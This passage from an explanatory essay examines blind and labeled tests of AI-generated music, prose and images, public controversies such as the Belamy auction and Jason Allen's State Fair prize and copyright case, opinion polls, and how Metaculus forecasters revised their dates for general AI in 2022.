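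Listeners also seem to have done worse than chance in the best-known test of music. The streaming company Deezer (2025) commissioned the polling firm Ipsos to survey 9,000 adults in eight countries. Participants heard three tracks and had to decide whether each was entirely AI-generated. Deezer announced that 97% had failed and concluded that 97% of people cannot tell the difference.

Deezer does not define failure. If it means getting at least one track wrong, people who guessed would fail 87.5% of the time, since they would have a one in eight chance of getting all three right. If they knew that exactly two of the tracks were by AI, they would fail two thirds of the time. The 97% failure rate is worse than guessing would produce in either case, which again suggests that people heard differences between the tracks but misinterpreted them.

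A single recording could account for this result. The human track was an excerpt from a 1970 album by the British rock band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). If listeners were evenly split on each of the two AI tracks and just 12% recognised the Juicy Lucy track as human, only 3% would get all three right. Another old recording might have produced a different headline. With one human song in the test, nobody can separate what listeners think about AI music from what they think about that song.

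Deezer also had an interest in the result. It has built a tool for detecting AI music, has applied for two patents on the technology, and advertises itself as the only streaming platform that labels such tracks. Those labels look more useful if listeners can't recognize AI music on their own. The survey used a large, properly balanced sample of people but only three songs.

### Trained writers against fine-tuned models

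The most informative experiment on prose used both expert judges and ordinary readers. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and paid them $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words. Each excerpt had to imitate one of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The writers received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of what should happen, and could take as long as they wanted.

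Three language models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the same instructions. The researchers then tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors and cut them into short passages. GPT-4o described what happened in each passage, and the researchers trained a separate copy of the model for each author to turn those descriptions back into the author's words. They excluded from the training data the original passages that the human writers were imitating.

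The judges were the 28 trained writers, who never assessed their own work, and 516 college-educated readers recruited online. They saw a human excerpt and an AI excerpt side by side in random order and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw the real author's passage and chose the excerpt closer to its style. Together they made 10,920 judgements.

Chakrabarty and his co-authors report the results as odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger than the percentages of votes do. If the AI excerpt wins 74% of comparisons, its odds of winning are 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8 to 1, and the human excerpt's are 0.26/0.74, or about 0.35 to 1. Dividing the first by the second gives roughly 8, close to the paper's ratio of 8.16. This ratio is the square of the AI excerpt's odds, so its square root gives those odds, which can be converted back to a percentage. In the table,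 50% would mean no preference.

| Judges | Question | Chose the prompted AI | Chose the fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | Which is better written? | 57% | 70% |
| General readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |

The experts and the general readers disagreed about which prose was better before the model was fine-tuned, but both groups preferred the machine's prose afterward. The experts preferred it narrowly on quality (58%, with an uncertainty range of about 52% to 63%) and clearly on style.

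The trained writers seem to have disliked the prompted excerpts partly because of machine habits unrelated to the particular authors. AI-detection software called Pangram flagged 97% of those excerpts as machine-made, and the higher its confidence, the less the trained writers liked the text. Clichés explained some of that connection. Pangram flagged only 3% of the excerpts produced after fine-tuning. General readers hadn't minded the machine habits. They also barely agreed about quality. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.08 in the first round, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers. Their 57% therefore reflects a slight overall preference among readers with widely conflicting tastes.

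Selection is less of a problem here than with Alexander's pictures, because each fine-tuned model contributed one excerpt, which was compared with all three human attempts to imitate the same author. But the writers might do better in their own voices than in Rushdie's, and they had seen 20 passages, whereas the machine had trained on nearly everything the author had published. The excerpts were also very short. Chakrabarty and colleagues say that the models they tested could not keep control of a plot and a theme over thousands of words, though they expected that to change, and developers have since replaced all three models with better ones.

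Fine-tuning a model and generating a novel's length of text cost a median of $81 per author, while the trained writers would have charged about $25,000. The true saving is smaller, because somebody would still have to steer and edit the raw text into a book.

The largest test of prose so far is a newspaper quiz, which Tures describes in *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?* The *New York Times* published the quiz, "Who's a Better Writer: A.I. or Humans?", by Kevin Roose and Stuart Thompson, on 9 March 2026. It asked readers which passage they preferred in each of five short pairs, one each from literary fiction, fantasy, science writing, historical fiction and poetry. More than 86,000 people took part, and 54% preferred the AI's writing. With that many readers, sampling error doesn't explain the majority, but there were only five pairs, and a different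 five could easily have moved the result by more than four points.

In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, the journalist Max Read calls the quiz "a deeply defective experiment", though he doubts that a better one would come out very differently. He thinks that people who seem to be stating a preference in these tests are often guessing which passage a human wrote. They want to prefer human writing, so they choose the passage that seems human. Because they wrongly expect machines to write strange or incoherent prose, they pick the smooth passage, which the machine wrote.

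Read's theory explains why people change their ratings to match who they believe the author is. It can't fully explain readers' taste for easy poems, because they had that taste long before they could suspect a machine of writing one. Davis recalls an experiment that the critic I. A. Richards described in 1929, in which he gave his students thirteen poems without the poets' names. Ease of reading was enough to mislead them into praising bombast by Alfred Noyes and sneering at John Donne and Gerard Manley Hopkins.

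Read also points out that developers train chatbots by showing people two answers and rewarding the model for the kind they choose. A quiz that asks which of two passages reads better closely resembles this training, which may help explain why the prompted models did well with general readers. It explains less about the fine-tuned models, which won more often because they had moved away from the usual chatbot style towards that of particular novelists.

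### The average person and the top tenth

An AI can beat most people at a task and still be well below the people who get paid for their work. Psychologists can compare a model with a whole population using a simple test called the Divergent Association Task, in which a person writes down ten words as different from one another as possible. A computer then measures how far apart the words are in meaning, using lists of numbers that represent how people use each word, and averages the distances. "Cat" and "dog", for example, are close together. *Is that AI platform more creative than you?*, from the University of Toronto Mississauga, explains that people's scores correlate with their results on other creativity tests, such as writing and problem solving.

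Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues (2024) compared several language models with 100,000 people on this task, in a study published in *Scientific Reports* in January 2026. GPT-4's average score was higher than the human average, and that of Google's GeminiPro was about equal to the human average. But the more creative half of the people averaged higher than any model, as Silicon Canals reports, and the top tenth were further ahead still.

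The comparison with the top half is easy to overinterpret. If human scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the top half is at about the 79th percentile, so GPT-4 could have beaten three quarters of the participants and still scored below that average. The comparison with the top tenth is more demanding, because the average member of that group is at about the 96th percentile. In both cases the researchers picked out the best people by their scores on the same test, and some of those people will have scored well partly by luck.

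In an earlier study, *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (2023), Chen and Ding found that the same model, GPT-4, scored much higher. It outscored 96% of people, which would put it about level with the average member of the top tenth. They got that figure by having the model always choose the most probable next word, which produces the same answer each time. Averaging over many varied answers gives a different result, and so may a different sample of people. A review in *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity* (2026) finds the same disagreement across other idea-generation tests, such as listing unusual uses for a brick, and attributes it largely to differences in method.

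A more basic doubt is whether naming unrelated words has much to do with making art. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) argues that the task measures only novelty, and compares the models with a program that picks words from a dictionary at random and so rarely puts "cat" after "dog". Boden made the same point about programs that shuffle notes.

Comparisons with professionals are therefore more useful. *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025) tested about twenty leading language models on word associations and found no significant difference between them and a representative sample of American adults. Professional actors did clearly better than the models. The best human score was 0.85, and the best model score was 0.83.

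*Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, 2025) compared pictures made by 50 professional artists, 49 laypeople of similar education, and GPT-4o. All of them used the same image generator, with prompts of at most 30 words. One task was to reproduce a picture as closely as possible. The other was to make a picture as different as possible from the one shown, but the first words of the prompt were fixed, so someone shown a car had to begin the prompt with a car.

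This was not a blind test, because no person judged the results. The researchers used CLIP, the network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, and calculated how similar two lists were with the formula

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squares. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5), or 0.96. Identical pictures score 1.

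The artists' copies were closer to the originals than the laypeople's by 0.03 on this scale, and their creative pictures were further from the originals than the laypeople's by 0.02. These differences are small but suggest that an artist's training is of some use even when the artist makes pictures only by typing. GPT-4o did about as well as the artists at copying and, on average, slightly better at making pictures that differed from the originals. The best results in both tasks came from people. The artists varied more than the laypeople in the creative task, so their average was a poor measure of what the best of them could do.

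Distance from a picture is a limited measure of creativity, and nobody assessed whether the results were good. The researchers did check that filling a prompt with random words was a poor strategy on average. A two-minute, 30-word task is also a strange way to measure people who had worked as artists for an average of 22 years.

### Whether AI makes stories more alike

Judges who see only one or two works at a time can't notice that many others are nearly the same. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an online experiment in which people wrote very short stories, some on their own and some with ideas from a language model. Readers found the stories written with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the least creative writers gained the most. But those stories were also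 more similar to one another. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which every writer does better by using the tool but readers have a narrower range of stories to choose from.

If AI helps weaker writers most, the best stories can get worse. Suppose the quality of stories follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of a hundred stories will typically score about 2.5. If AI raises the average to 0.3 but shrinks the standard deviation to 0.75, the best of a hundred will score only about 2.2. Someone who reads a random story will get a better one on average, but an editor who publishes only the best of a hundred will typically get a worse one. Doshi and Hauser did not measure this effect, and a good writer who ignores the AI's advice would avoid it.

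Variety is also lost when a model writes alone. In *Echoes in AI* (2025), GPT-4 wrote continuations of the opening of a short story by Kafka. They used different words, so a program comparing phrases would count them as new, but their plots were conventional and much alike. Kafka's own ending was unlike them. In the picture experiment, GPT-4o's images were also more similar to one another than the artists' were.

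Later work suggests that the sameness depends on how people use the model. Doshi and Hauser had used a single prompt to generate the story ideas, and *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) hypothesized that this was the cause. The study repeated their method, then extended the experiment by having the model play a range of characters when it proposed ideas. With these ideas, the stories did not lose their variety.

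Dividing the work differently may also help. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024) compared arrangements in which the AI did more or less of the writing. When people still helped find the idea and outline the plot, their stories were not significantly more alike in genre than stories written without AI. As the AI did more, the stories drew less on the writers' own experience and more on popular genres. Genre is a coarse measure, though, because two fantasy stories count as equally alike whether they share a plot or have only the genre in common.

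People can therefore get varied ideas from these models, but it takes some effort. Most people who ask a chatbot for a story idea probably don't first assign it a character, and many use the same few chatbots, so the original experiment may be closer to ordinary use than the improved one.

### What a blind test can settle

A blind test can establish whether particular judges value a particular work when they don't know its origin. Simon and Newell claimed in 1957 that critics would value music composed by a computer, and there is now good evidence for the same claim about short prose. In Chakrabarty's experiment, trained writers, the sort of critics Simon had in mind, preferred the fine-tuned machine's writing by a small margin.

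The judges' judgments apply only to the conditions of the test. In *Artt in the Age of Artifficial Intelligence*, the game designer Frank Lantz agrees with Read's earlier remark that Alexander's quiz measured people's reactions to image files, which lack the size, surface and setting of real paintings. This affects the human works more, since many of the AI pictures only ever existed as files.

People also choose differently outside a test. Deezer says that AI tracks made up over a third of the music it received each day in late 2025 but about 0.5% of plays, and that up to 70% of those plays were fraudulent. Part of the gap exists because Deezer leaves AI tracks out of its recommendations. Listeners who can't tell AI songs from human ones may also have no reason to look for AI songs among millions of others.

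Judges also get better at spotting imitations. In the twentieth century the Dutch forger Han van Meegeren sold paintings that experts accepted as Vermeers. The economist Scott Sumner, in *School of Rembrandt, fake Vermeers, and AI art*, writes that even a mediocre critic can now easily see that the paintings are inferior. Readers who have spent years with chatbots may come to recognise their prose as easily, in which case the results of a blind test from 2024 would not hold for later readers. Developers will change the prose as well, so researchers would have to repeat the tests to know whether readers can recognise it.

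A blind test cannot show that the maker of a work is creative, because the judges see only the work and not how it was made. In the poetry experiment, one of ChatGPT's imitations of Chaucer was the opening of the *Canterbury Tales* with a few lines missing. Participants could have been right to give the poem full marks for originality even though ChatGPT had only reproduced it, and they would have been marked wrong for saying that a human wrote it.

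## How the public reacted to AI art

Outside an experiment, people usually know or soon find out that a machine helped make a work. Two events made the use of AI in art a subject of argument well beyond AI research. In 2018 Christie's sold a portrait that a French group had made with a neural network, and in 2022 a picture made with Midjourney won a prize at the Colorado State Fair.

### The Portrait of Edmond de Belamy

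On 25 October 2018, Christie's in New York auctioned an AI-generated portrait of a fictional man, Edmond de Belamy. The blurred picture shows a stout man in a dark coat and looks unfinished. Christie's had estimated it at $7,000 to $10,000, but an anonymous telephone bidder paid $432,500, according to *There's Brewing Drama Behind That AI-Generated Painting Christie's Sold for $432,500* (Dobush, 2018). That price includes the buyer's fee, which estimates leave out. *The First AI-Generated Portrait Ever Sold at Auction Shatters Expectations, Fetching $432,500*, from Artnet News, gives the winning bid as $350,000, 35 times the top of the estimate.

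Obvious, a group of three people in Paris, had made the portrait with a GAN, a pair of competing neural networks invented by Ian Goodfellow. The name "Belamy" is a pun on Goodfellow, since *bel ami* is French for "good friend". Hugo Caselles-Dupré, one of the three, explained the method to Christie's in *Obvious and the interface between art and artificial intelligence*. The group gave the system 15,000 portraits from the fourteenth to the twentieth centuries. A generator made new pictures, and a discriminator classified pictures as human-made or generated.

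In place of a signature, Obvious printed the formula for training a GAN:

min_G max_D E_x[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here D(x) is the probability the discriminator gives that picture x is real, G(z) is the picture the generator makes from random numbers z, and E means an average. The discriminator learns to maximize the total, and the generator learns to minimize it. Suppose the discriminator gives real portraits a probability of 0.9 and the generator's pictures 0.2. The total is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33. If the generator improves until its pictures get 0.6, the total falls to log 0.9 + log 0.4, or about −1.02. The formula applies to any GAN of the original kind, so using it as a signature identifies the method but not who made the picture.

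Christie's told buyers that the portrait was "not the product of a human mind". *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine et al., 2020) lists several people who contributed to it, including Goodfellow, three researchers who developed the version of the GAN that Obvious used, and Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist who had put his code for making Renaissance-style pictures online. Obvious seems to have used Barrat's code with few changes. Barrat said the group had quickly begun producing work identical to the output of networks he had already trained and published. Obvious selected, printed and marketed the portrait, and neither Barrat nor the researchers received any money from the sale.

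Caselles-Dupré offered Christie's two answers about who the artist was, and neither gives much credit to Barrat. He said it was the machine if the artist is the one who creates the image, but Obvious if the artist is the one with the vision and the message.

Epstein and colleagues also tested whether calling a program an artist changes who gets credit. About 320 people read a story about an AI artwork. The story presented the AI either as a tool used by a human artist or as an artist itself. Participants then divided responsibility among those involved, and split up to $400,000 in prize money or fines among the humans. Those who read about an AI artist assigned less to the human artist and more to the technologist who had built the learning algorithm.

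The published statistics imply that people who read about a tool gave the human artist a larger share of the money than people who read about an AI artist, by about 0.6 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the first group gave the artist a larger share than about 73% of the second group did. The difference in responsibility was smaller, roughly 0.4 standard deviations. These were judgements about an invented story, but they suggest that Christie's wording could affect what people thought Obvious had done.

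The price is poor evidence of what the public thought about AI art. Two determined bidders can drive up an auction price, and these two were competing for what Christie's had advertised as the first work of its kind. They may have wanted a piece of history and not cared much for the picture.

### The prize at the Colorado State Fair

In August 2022 Jason Allen, a 39-year-old maker of tabletop games, won first place at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which shows figures in a grand hall looking through a huge round window at a bright landscape. The category was "digital arts/digitally-manipulated photography", in the division for emerging artists, according to Metz in *AI won an art contest, and artists are furious*. The prize was $300. Eleven people had entered 18 pieces, three of them Allen's.

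The rules allowed any artistic practice that used digital technology, and Allen had submitted the work under the name "Jason M. Allen via Midjourney". But Roose (2022) reports in *An A.I.-Generated Picture Won an Art Prize. Artists Aren’t Happy* that neither judge knew Midjourney was an AI program. Both said afterwards that they would have given him the prize anyway. They had liked the story the picture told, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With Artificial Intelligence Wins at State Fair*.

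The contest was an accidental blind test with two judges and a small field. The judges' original decision is better evidence than their later comments, because people who have awarded a prize in public have a reason to defend it. The decision shows that two people with some expertise thought a picture made with AI was the best of a modest group.

Allen said he had spent more than 80 hours on his three entries. He started with prompts for women in frilly dresses and space helmets, then repeatedly reworded them to adjust the light and colour, producing about 900 images. He used Photoshop to repair the ones he chose, adding a head to a woman Midjourney had generated without one, and another program to enlarge them for printing on canvas.

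Allen posted news of his win on Midjourney's chat server. It spread to Twitter, where many artists were furious. One user thought the competition was unfair, writing that the win was wrong for the same reason "we don't let robots participate in the Olympics". The digital artist RJ Palmer raised the issue of consent, objecting that developers had trained the program on the work of living artists. The cartoonist Matt Bors said that illustrators felt the program had removed the need to hire them. All three complaints are more serious if the program makes good pictures.

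Others defended Allen and compared Midjourney to Photoshop, though Allen himself told Roose, "Art is dead, dude. It's over. A.I. won. Humans lost." Roose notes that many painters also recoiled from the camera, and that Baudelaire considered photography art's mortal enemy. The camera comparison supports Allen on effort but not on consent, because nobody had to copy paintings to build a camera.

The fair continued to allow AI in the competition. Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With A.I. Won a State Fair Last Year* reports that from 2023 entrants had to disclose whether they had used AI.

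### Who is the author?

Allen applied to register the copyright in September 2022. He had named Midjourney on his entry to the fair but did not mention AI in this application, and the examiner knew he had used it only from the news. Asked to explain, Allen said he had entered prompts and revisions "at least 624 times" to get the first version of the image. The Copyright Office asked him to exclude from his claim the parts Midjourney had generated. He declined, and the Office refused registration three times.

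The U.S. Copyright Office's Review Board issued the last refusal, *Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, on 5 September 2023. American copyright protects only works authored by humans. The Board accepted that writing prompts can be creative, and that a prompt might itself deserve protection as writing. But it held that Allen had not formed the image, because the result depended on how Midjourney processed his words. He had tried hundreds of prompts and then cropped one acceptable picture from a set of four. The Board compared him to a man who had claimed copyright in a living garden and lost because he did not control what grew.

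Allen cited his 624 attempts as proof of labour, but by this reasoning they hurt his case, because the Board took them as proof that he could not make the program do what he wanted. Few people would say that a client who rejected 600 sketches from an illustrator drew the final one, even though the client had also worked hard.

Allen sued the U.S. Copyright Office in a federal court in Colorado. In his motion of August 2025, quoted in IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025), he pointed out that the work "literally won a state art competition". The win is evidence of the picture's quality but has little bearing on who made it. In January 2026 the Office replied, in *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), that Allen had supplied ideas and chosen among results. It added that it would probably have registered the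 work if he had disclaimed the machine's part, as people had done with hundreds of other works by January 2025. His copyright would then have covered only his own changes.

Allen's case was still pending on 25 November 2026, according to Myers's *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?* (2026), so the Board's 2023 refusal remained the latest ruling on the picture. On 2 March, the Supreme Court had declined to hear a different case, leaving a decision against Stephen Thaler in place without ruling on the issue itself. Thaler, a computer scientist, wanted copyright in a picture that he said his system had made independently (Reuters, *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Dispute Over AI Material*, 2026), whereas Allen claims that he was the author and Midjourney was his instrument.

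Part of the Board's argument depends on how good image generators were in 2022. The Board said Midjourney did not understand grammar or sentence structure as people do and did not treat prompts as specific instructions. DALL-E 2 had the same weakness when it put the fox's lipstick on the astronaut. GPT-4o follows such descriptions far better, so a person who writes a long prompt today has more control over the picture. The Office could still answer that even a detailed description is only an idea, and that the program determines how each face and fold of cloth looks. Allen's case is unlikely to settle this for newer models, because the court reviews the decision on the evidence the Office had at the time.

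### Opinion polls before and after 2022

Someone can believe that AI makes good pictures and expect it to make better ones, but still want it to stop. Matt Bors, for instance, expected AI art to devalue art in the long run, which is both a prediction and an objection. Pollsters have to ask about quality, expected progress and approval separately to find out which of these opinions changed.

AI Impacts asked researchers about machine-made songs and novels before and after image generators became popular. No equivalent series seems to exist for the general public. Polls therefore cannot show how many people changed their minds about whether machines can make art, but many probably did, given the many startled reactions in 2022.

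The nearest substitute for polling on AI art is a Pew Research Center question about AI in general. Since 2021, Pew, an American polling organisation, has asked US adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

| Survey | People asked | More concerned | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 10,260 | 37% | 18% |
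| December 2022 | 11,004 | 38% | 15% |
| August 2023 | 11,201 | 52% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 5,410 | 51% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 5,023 | 50% | 10% |

DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion reached the public between the first two surveys, and concern rose by one point, within the margin of error. Over the next eight months, as ChatGPT spread, it rose by 14 points. This suggests that chatbots, and the news about them, worried the general public more than AI images did. The argument over Allen's prize took place largely among artists and people who follow technology. But the survey question measures whether people welcome AI, so it could miss people who became convinced that machines could paint but felt no more worried.

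Pew's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports that in the June 2025 survey, 53% of Americans thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, while 16% thought it would make them better. These answers are expectations about human ability, and are weak evidence of what people think about AI's own creativity. A respondent might expect people to stop practising because AI writes so well, or because they will settle for bad AI writing.

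There is little evidence on that expectation. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, people wrote better stories with ideas from a language model. A person could produce better work with such a tool and still lose the skill, but the researchers did not test how well the participants wrote afterwards without one.

The same Pew survey found that 76% thought it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether a person or AI had made a picture, video or text, and 53% had little or no confidence that they could. The 53% figure is closer to a measure of what people believe AI can do, and it is realistic given how people score in blind tests. The 76% figure shows that most people still want to know who made something even if they cannot see any difference.

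### The same work with a different label

Experimenters can measure how much a work's stated origin matters by showing everyone the same work and randomly labeling it as made by a person or by AI. Any difference in average ratings between the two groups must then come from the label or from chance.

*Defending humankind* (Millet et al., 2023) reports four experiments with a total of 1,708 participants. People liked the same artwork less when it was labeled as made by AI. They also considered it less creative, which the researchers think led them to feel less awe. The effect was stronger among people who believed that only humans can be creative. The researchers concluded that participants were defending their belief that humans are special, which machine art had threatened.

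Horton, White and Iyengar (2023), in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, found a similar penalty for art labelled as AI-made across six experiments with 2,965 participants. It appeared even when people said they could not distinguish AI work from human work, and when they believed a person had collaborated with the AI. People also judged pictures labelled as human-made to be more creative when they compared them with pictures labelled as AI-made. If this happens outside the laboratory, a large supply of AI-made images could raise the standing of work that artists can prove is their own.

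For writing, the penalty is persistent but fairly small. In *The artificial intelligence disclosure penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments with more than 27,000 people and found that ratings fell by about 6% on average when readers learned that AI had been involved. A penalty of this size could reverse a close contest. If readers rate a machine's story 5.0 and a human's 4.8 without knowing who wrote them, labeling the stories would lower the machine's score to about 4.7, and the human's story would win.

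Millet's explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it. Someone who believes only humans can be creative will give a machine's picture a low creativity score to be consistent, whether or not they feel threatened. The researchers also couldn't assign that belief at random, so people who hold it may differ in other ways, such as how much they care about art. A better test would be to threaten some participants' sense of human uniqueness in a way unrelated to art and see whether they then marked AI pictures down further.

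It is also unclear whether a lower rating is a mistake. A buyer who learns that a Vermeer is a forgery will pay much less for it, though the paint has not changed. *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, a study of attitudes to AI art, cites Walter Benjamin's 1935 argument that photography and film weakened the "aura", or unique presence, of an original work. The label is relevant to people who value a picture because it reflects a particular person's effort and experience. But if they also say that the colours have become uglier, the label has affected their perception of the colours, about which it gives no information.

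*Beyond ethics and aesthetics* argues that concerns about copyright and lost jobs do not fully explain public reactions to AI art, which range from fascination to persistent resistance. Christie's profited from the fascination when it sold the Belamy portrait, whose main attraction was its supposed authorship by a machine. The same picture by an unknown human painter would probably have sold for far less. An AI label can therefore add value when the work is the first of its kind, but that advantage had gone by the time hundreds of millions of people could make such pictures at home.

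### Did people change their standards?

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter quoted a rule he credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Once a programmer gets a machine to do something that seemed to need intelligence, people stop thinking the task needs intelligence. Supporters of AI art often accuse people of doing the same with creativity. Their opponents reply that a machine's success can be good evidence that the old test was bad.

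People who accuse critics of changing their standards for creativity can point to a long record. People said that chess required thought until a machine won at it, and Hofstadter then said that it did not. For decades, a sonnet or a beautiful melody was the standard example of what no machine could produce. Now that anyone can get a passable sonnet in seconds, critics say that creativity requires lived experience, intention or a new style. People used to mention these requirements less often than the sonnet, which is odd if the requirements were always so important. Labelling experiments add to the suspicion, because people call the same picture less creative when it is labelled as made by AI.

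On the other side, people cared about the test only as a sign of other abilities. A person who can multiply ten-digit numbers in their head is probably good at mathematics, but a pocket calculator is not, because it lacks the other skills that usually accompany this one in people. Hofstadter expected a chess champion to have general intelligence too. Deep Blue refuted that prediction, so he was right to give up chess as a test.

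Some of the standards people apply to AI art are also older than AI's successes. Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that a machine's sonnet would not count unless the machine had felt something. The Copyright Office's decision on Allen's picture quotes the Office's annual report for 1965 on whether a computer was "merely being an assisting instrument" or had itself conceived and executed the work. It would be unfair to accuse people who hold these views of changing their standards in response to AI's successes, although the standards may have been wrong from the start.

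The best evidence for telling the two explanations apart is what a critic wrote before the machine succeeded. The next is whether the critic applies the new standard to people. Someone who says that Allen merely selected from 900 images should have the same doubts about a photographer who takes 900 frames and prints one, or explain the difference. Both could answer that they did more than select, since the photographer chose where to stand and when to press the shutter, and Allen chose the words of his prompts.

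If writing sonnets is a bad test, machines that pass it should fail at related tasks that a human poet manages easily, such as explaining why one word works better than another. The same kind of argument worked for Deep Blue, which could only play chess. It is weaker for large language models, which can discuss a poem, revise it and answer Turing's questions about a summer's day. A critic who now rejects the sonnet as a test has to name something else that the models cannot do, or require that they feel emotion, as Jefferson did from the start.

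A survey could test whether people make an exception for machines when they judge creativity. Researchers would record what people say a machine-written novel would have to achieve before they called the machine creative, then ask the same people again after a machine had achieved it. They would also show participants human novels that fail any new requirement. If most participants dropped their old standard but still called those human authors creative, they would be making an exception for machines.

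## How forecasters changed their dates for general AI

Since January 2020, Metaculus, the forecasting site whose users predicted the outcome of the five-prompt bet, has collected predictions of when AI will match human ability. Users can revise their answers at any time and give reasons in the comments, so the site is a useful record of when an attentive group changed its mind. In April 2022, the month OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, users' forecasts changed more sharply than at any time before.

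### What Metaculus counts as weakly general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can do. Metaculus has one question about general AI and an easier one about "weakly general" AI. The original wording of the easier one, in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, sets four tests for a single system:

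- It passes a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver Loebner Prize, a former chatbot competition.
- It scores at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to.
- It does as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages.
- It learns the video game Montezuma's Revenge and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

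The system must also be able to talk about what it is doing, for example by explaining its answer to a mathematics problem, so developers cannot bundle four separate programs together. A typical graduate could do all of this easily, and a system that did it might still be useless for most jobs. The harder question also requires tasks such as passing programming interviews and assembling a Lego set.

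None of the four tests requires making a picture, a song or a story, although an interrogator could ask for a sonnet, as Turing's did. Image generators could therefore affect this date only by changing forecasters' views of AI in general.

### The fall of April 2022

Forecasters first gave weakly general AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2055, according to Alexander's 2023 review of AI forecasts. That date fell to about 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, then rose to 2047 by October 2021, though nothing had obviously gone wrong in AI research. Some forecasters may have expected a GPT-4 by then and taken its absence as a bad sign.

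In the week before 18 April 2022, forecasters' date for general AI dropped from the 2040s back to 2033. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), Alexander linked the drop to three announcements. He listed DALL-E 2 first, followed by PaLM, a large language model from Google, and DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, which argued that developers could train better models with the same computing power. Alexander did not think any of them was a bigger advance than GPT-3 or the first DALL-E, and he found it strange that forecasters had halved the remaining time in a week.

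When he returned to the subject in 2023, he reported that most commenters had credited PaLM. He did not mention DALL-E 2 as a cause, but he added Gato, a single network announced by DeepMind in May 2022 that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm.

The commenters' main reason was that PaLM worked better than GPT-3 without any new idea. A user called TryingToPredictFuture wrote that Google could now turn money into smarter AI almost automatically, by adding more chips, and that no limit was in sight. Earlier papers had proposed scaling laws, formulas for how a model improves with more computing power and data, and PaLM's results seemed to confirm that these held for much larger models. One commenter admitted that the results were predictable but said they still removed uncertainty.

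TemetNosce, one of the site's hundred best forecasters, thought the sudden change was indefensible. He wrote that the community had been "wildly out of line with progress in the field beforehand". He expected weakly general AI in the middle or late 2020s, and was more worried that nobody would bother to give a single AI all the tests than that no AI could pass them within a decade.

Some of the fall may have come from new forecasters joining, rather than existing ones changing their minds. The number of forecasters on the question rose from 284 to 354 in about a month. If the site took the middle answer, and all 70 newcomers gave early dates, the new middle would be the 107th earliest answer of the original group instead of the 142nd. Alexander also worried about an information cascade, in which people adopt an opinion because others around them have. Many Metaculus forecasters read the forum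 LessWrong, where the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had published a very pessimistic post about AI at the start of the month.

Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, suggested another reason why the timing is misleading. He wrote that people sometimes change a forecast because they have thought the arguments through more carefully, but that they often do this around a "splashy" event because it prompts them to revisit and discuss the subject. He had not touched his own forecast for two years before he revisited it that April and May. So a forecaster could have started rethinking because DALL-E 2's pictures were startling, then honestly named PaLM as the reason for the new date. The comments are better evidence of which arguments people found convincing than of what made them look for arguments.

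In Alexander's account, neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 changed the forecast date for general AI much. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, however, reports that the date was January 2026 by July 2023. Alexander was unimpressed that forecasters had cut about 20 years from the date after GPT-3, put 15 back for almost no reason, and then cut it further because of papers that confirmed what most of them already believed.

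Metaculus has done better on questions with quicker answers. Alexander cites forecaster Vasco Grilo's analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, which compared the site's forecasts with a simple formula based on how often similar things had happened before. The site beat the formula by 1.25 points across all the questions and by 0.88 on the 56 about AI. These questions had all been settled, so they provide little evidence of how well the same people can date something that may be decades away.

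### How far one result should move a forecast

Judging whether the forecasters overreacted requires a rule for how much a result should change an opinion. The standard rule is Bayesian updating, in which the size of the change depends on how likely the result was under each rival hypothesis.

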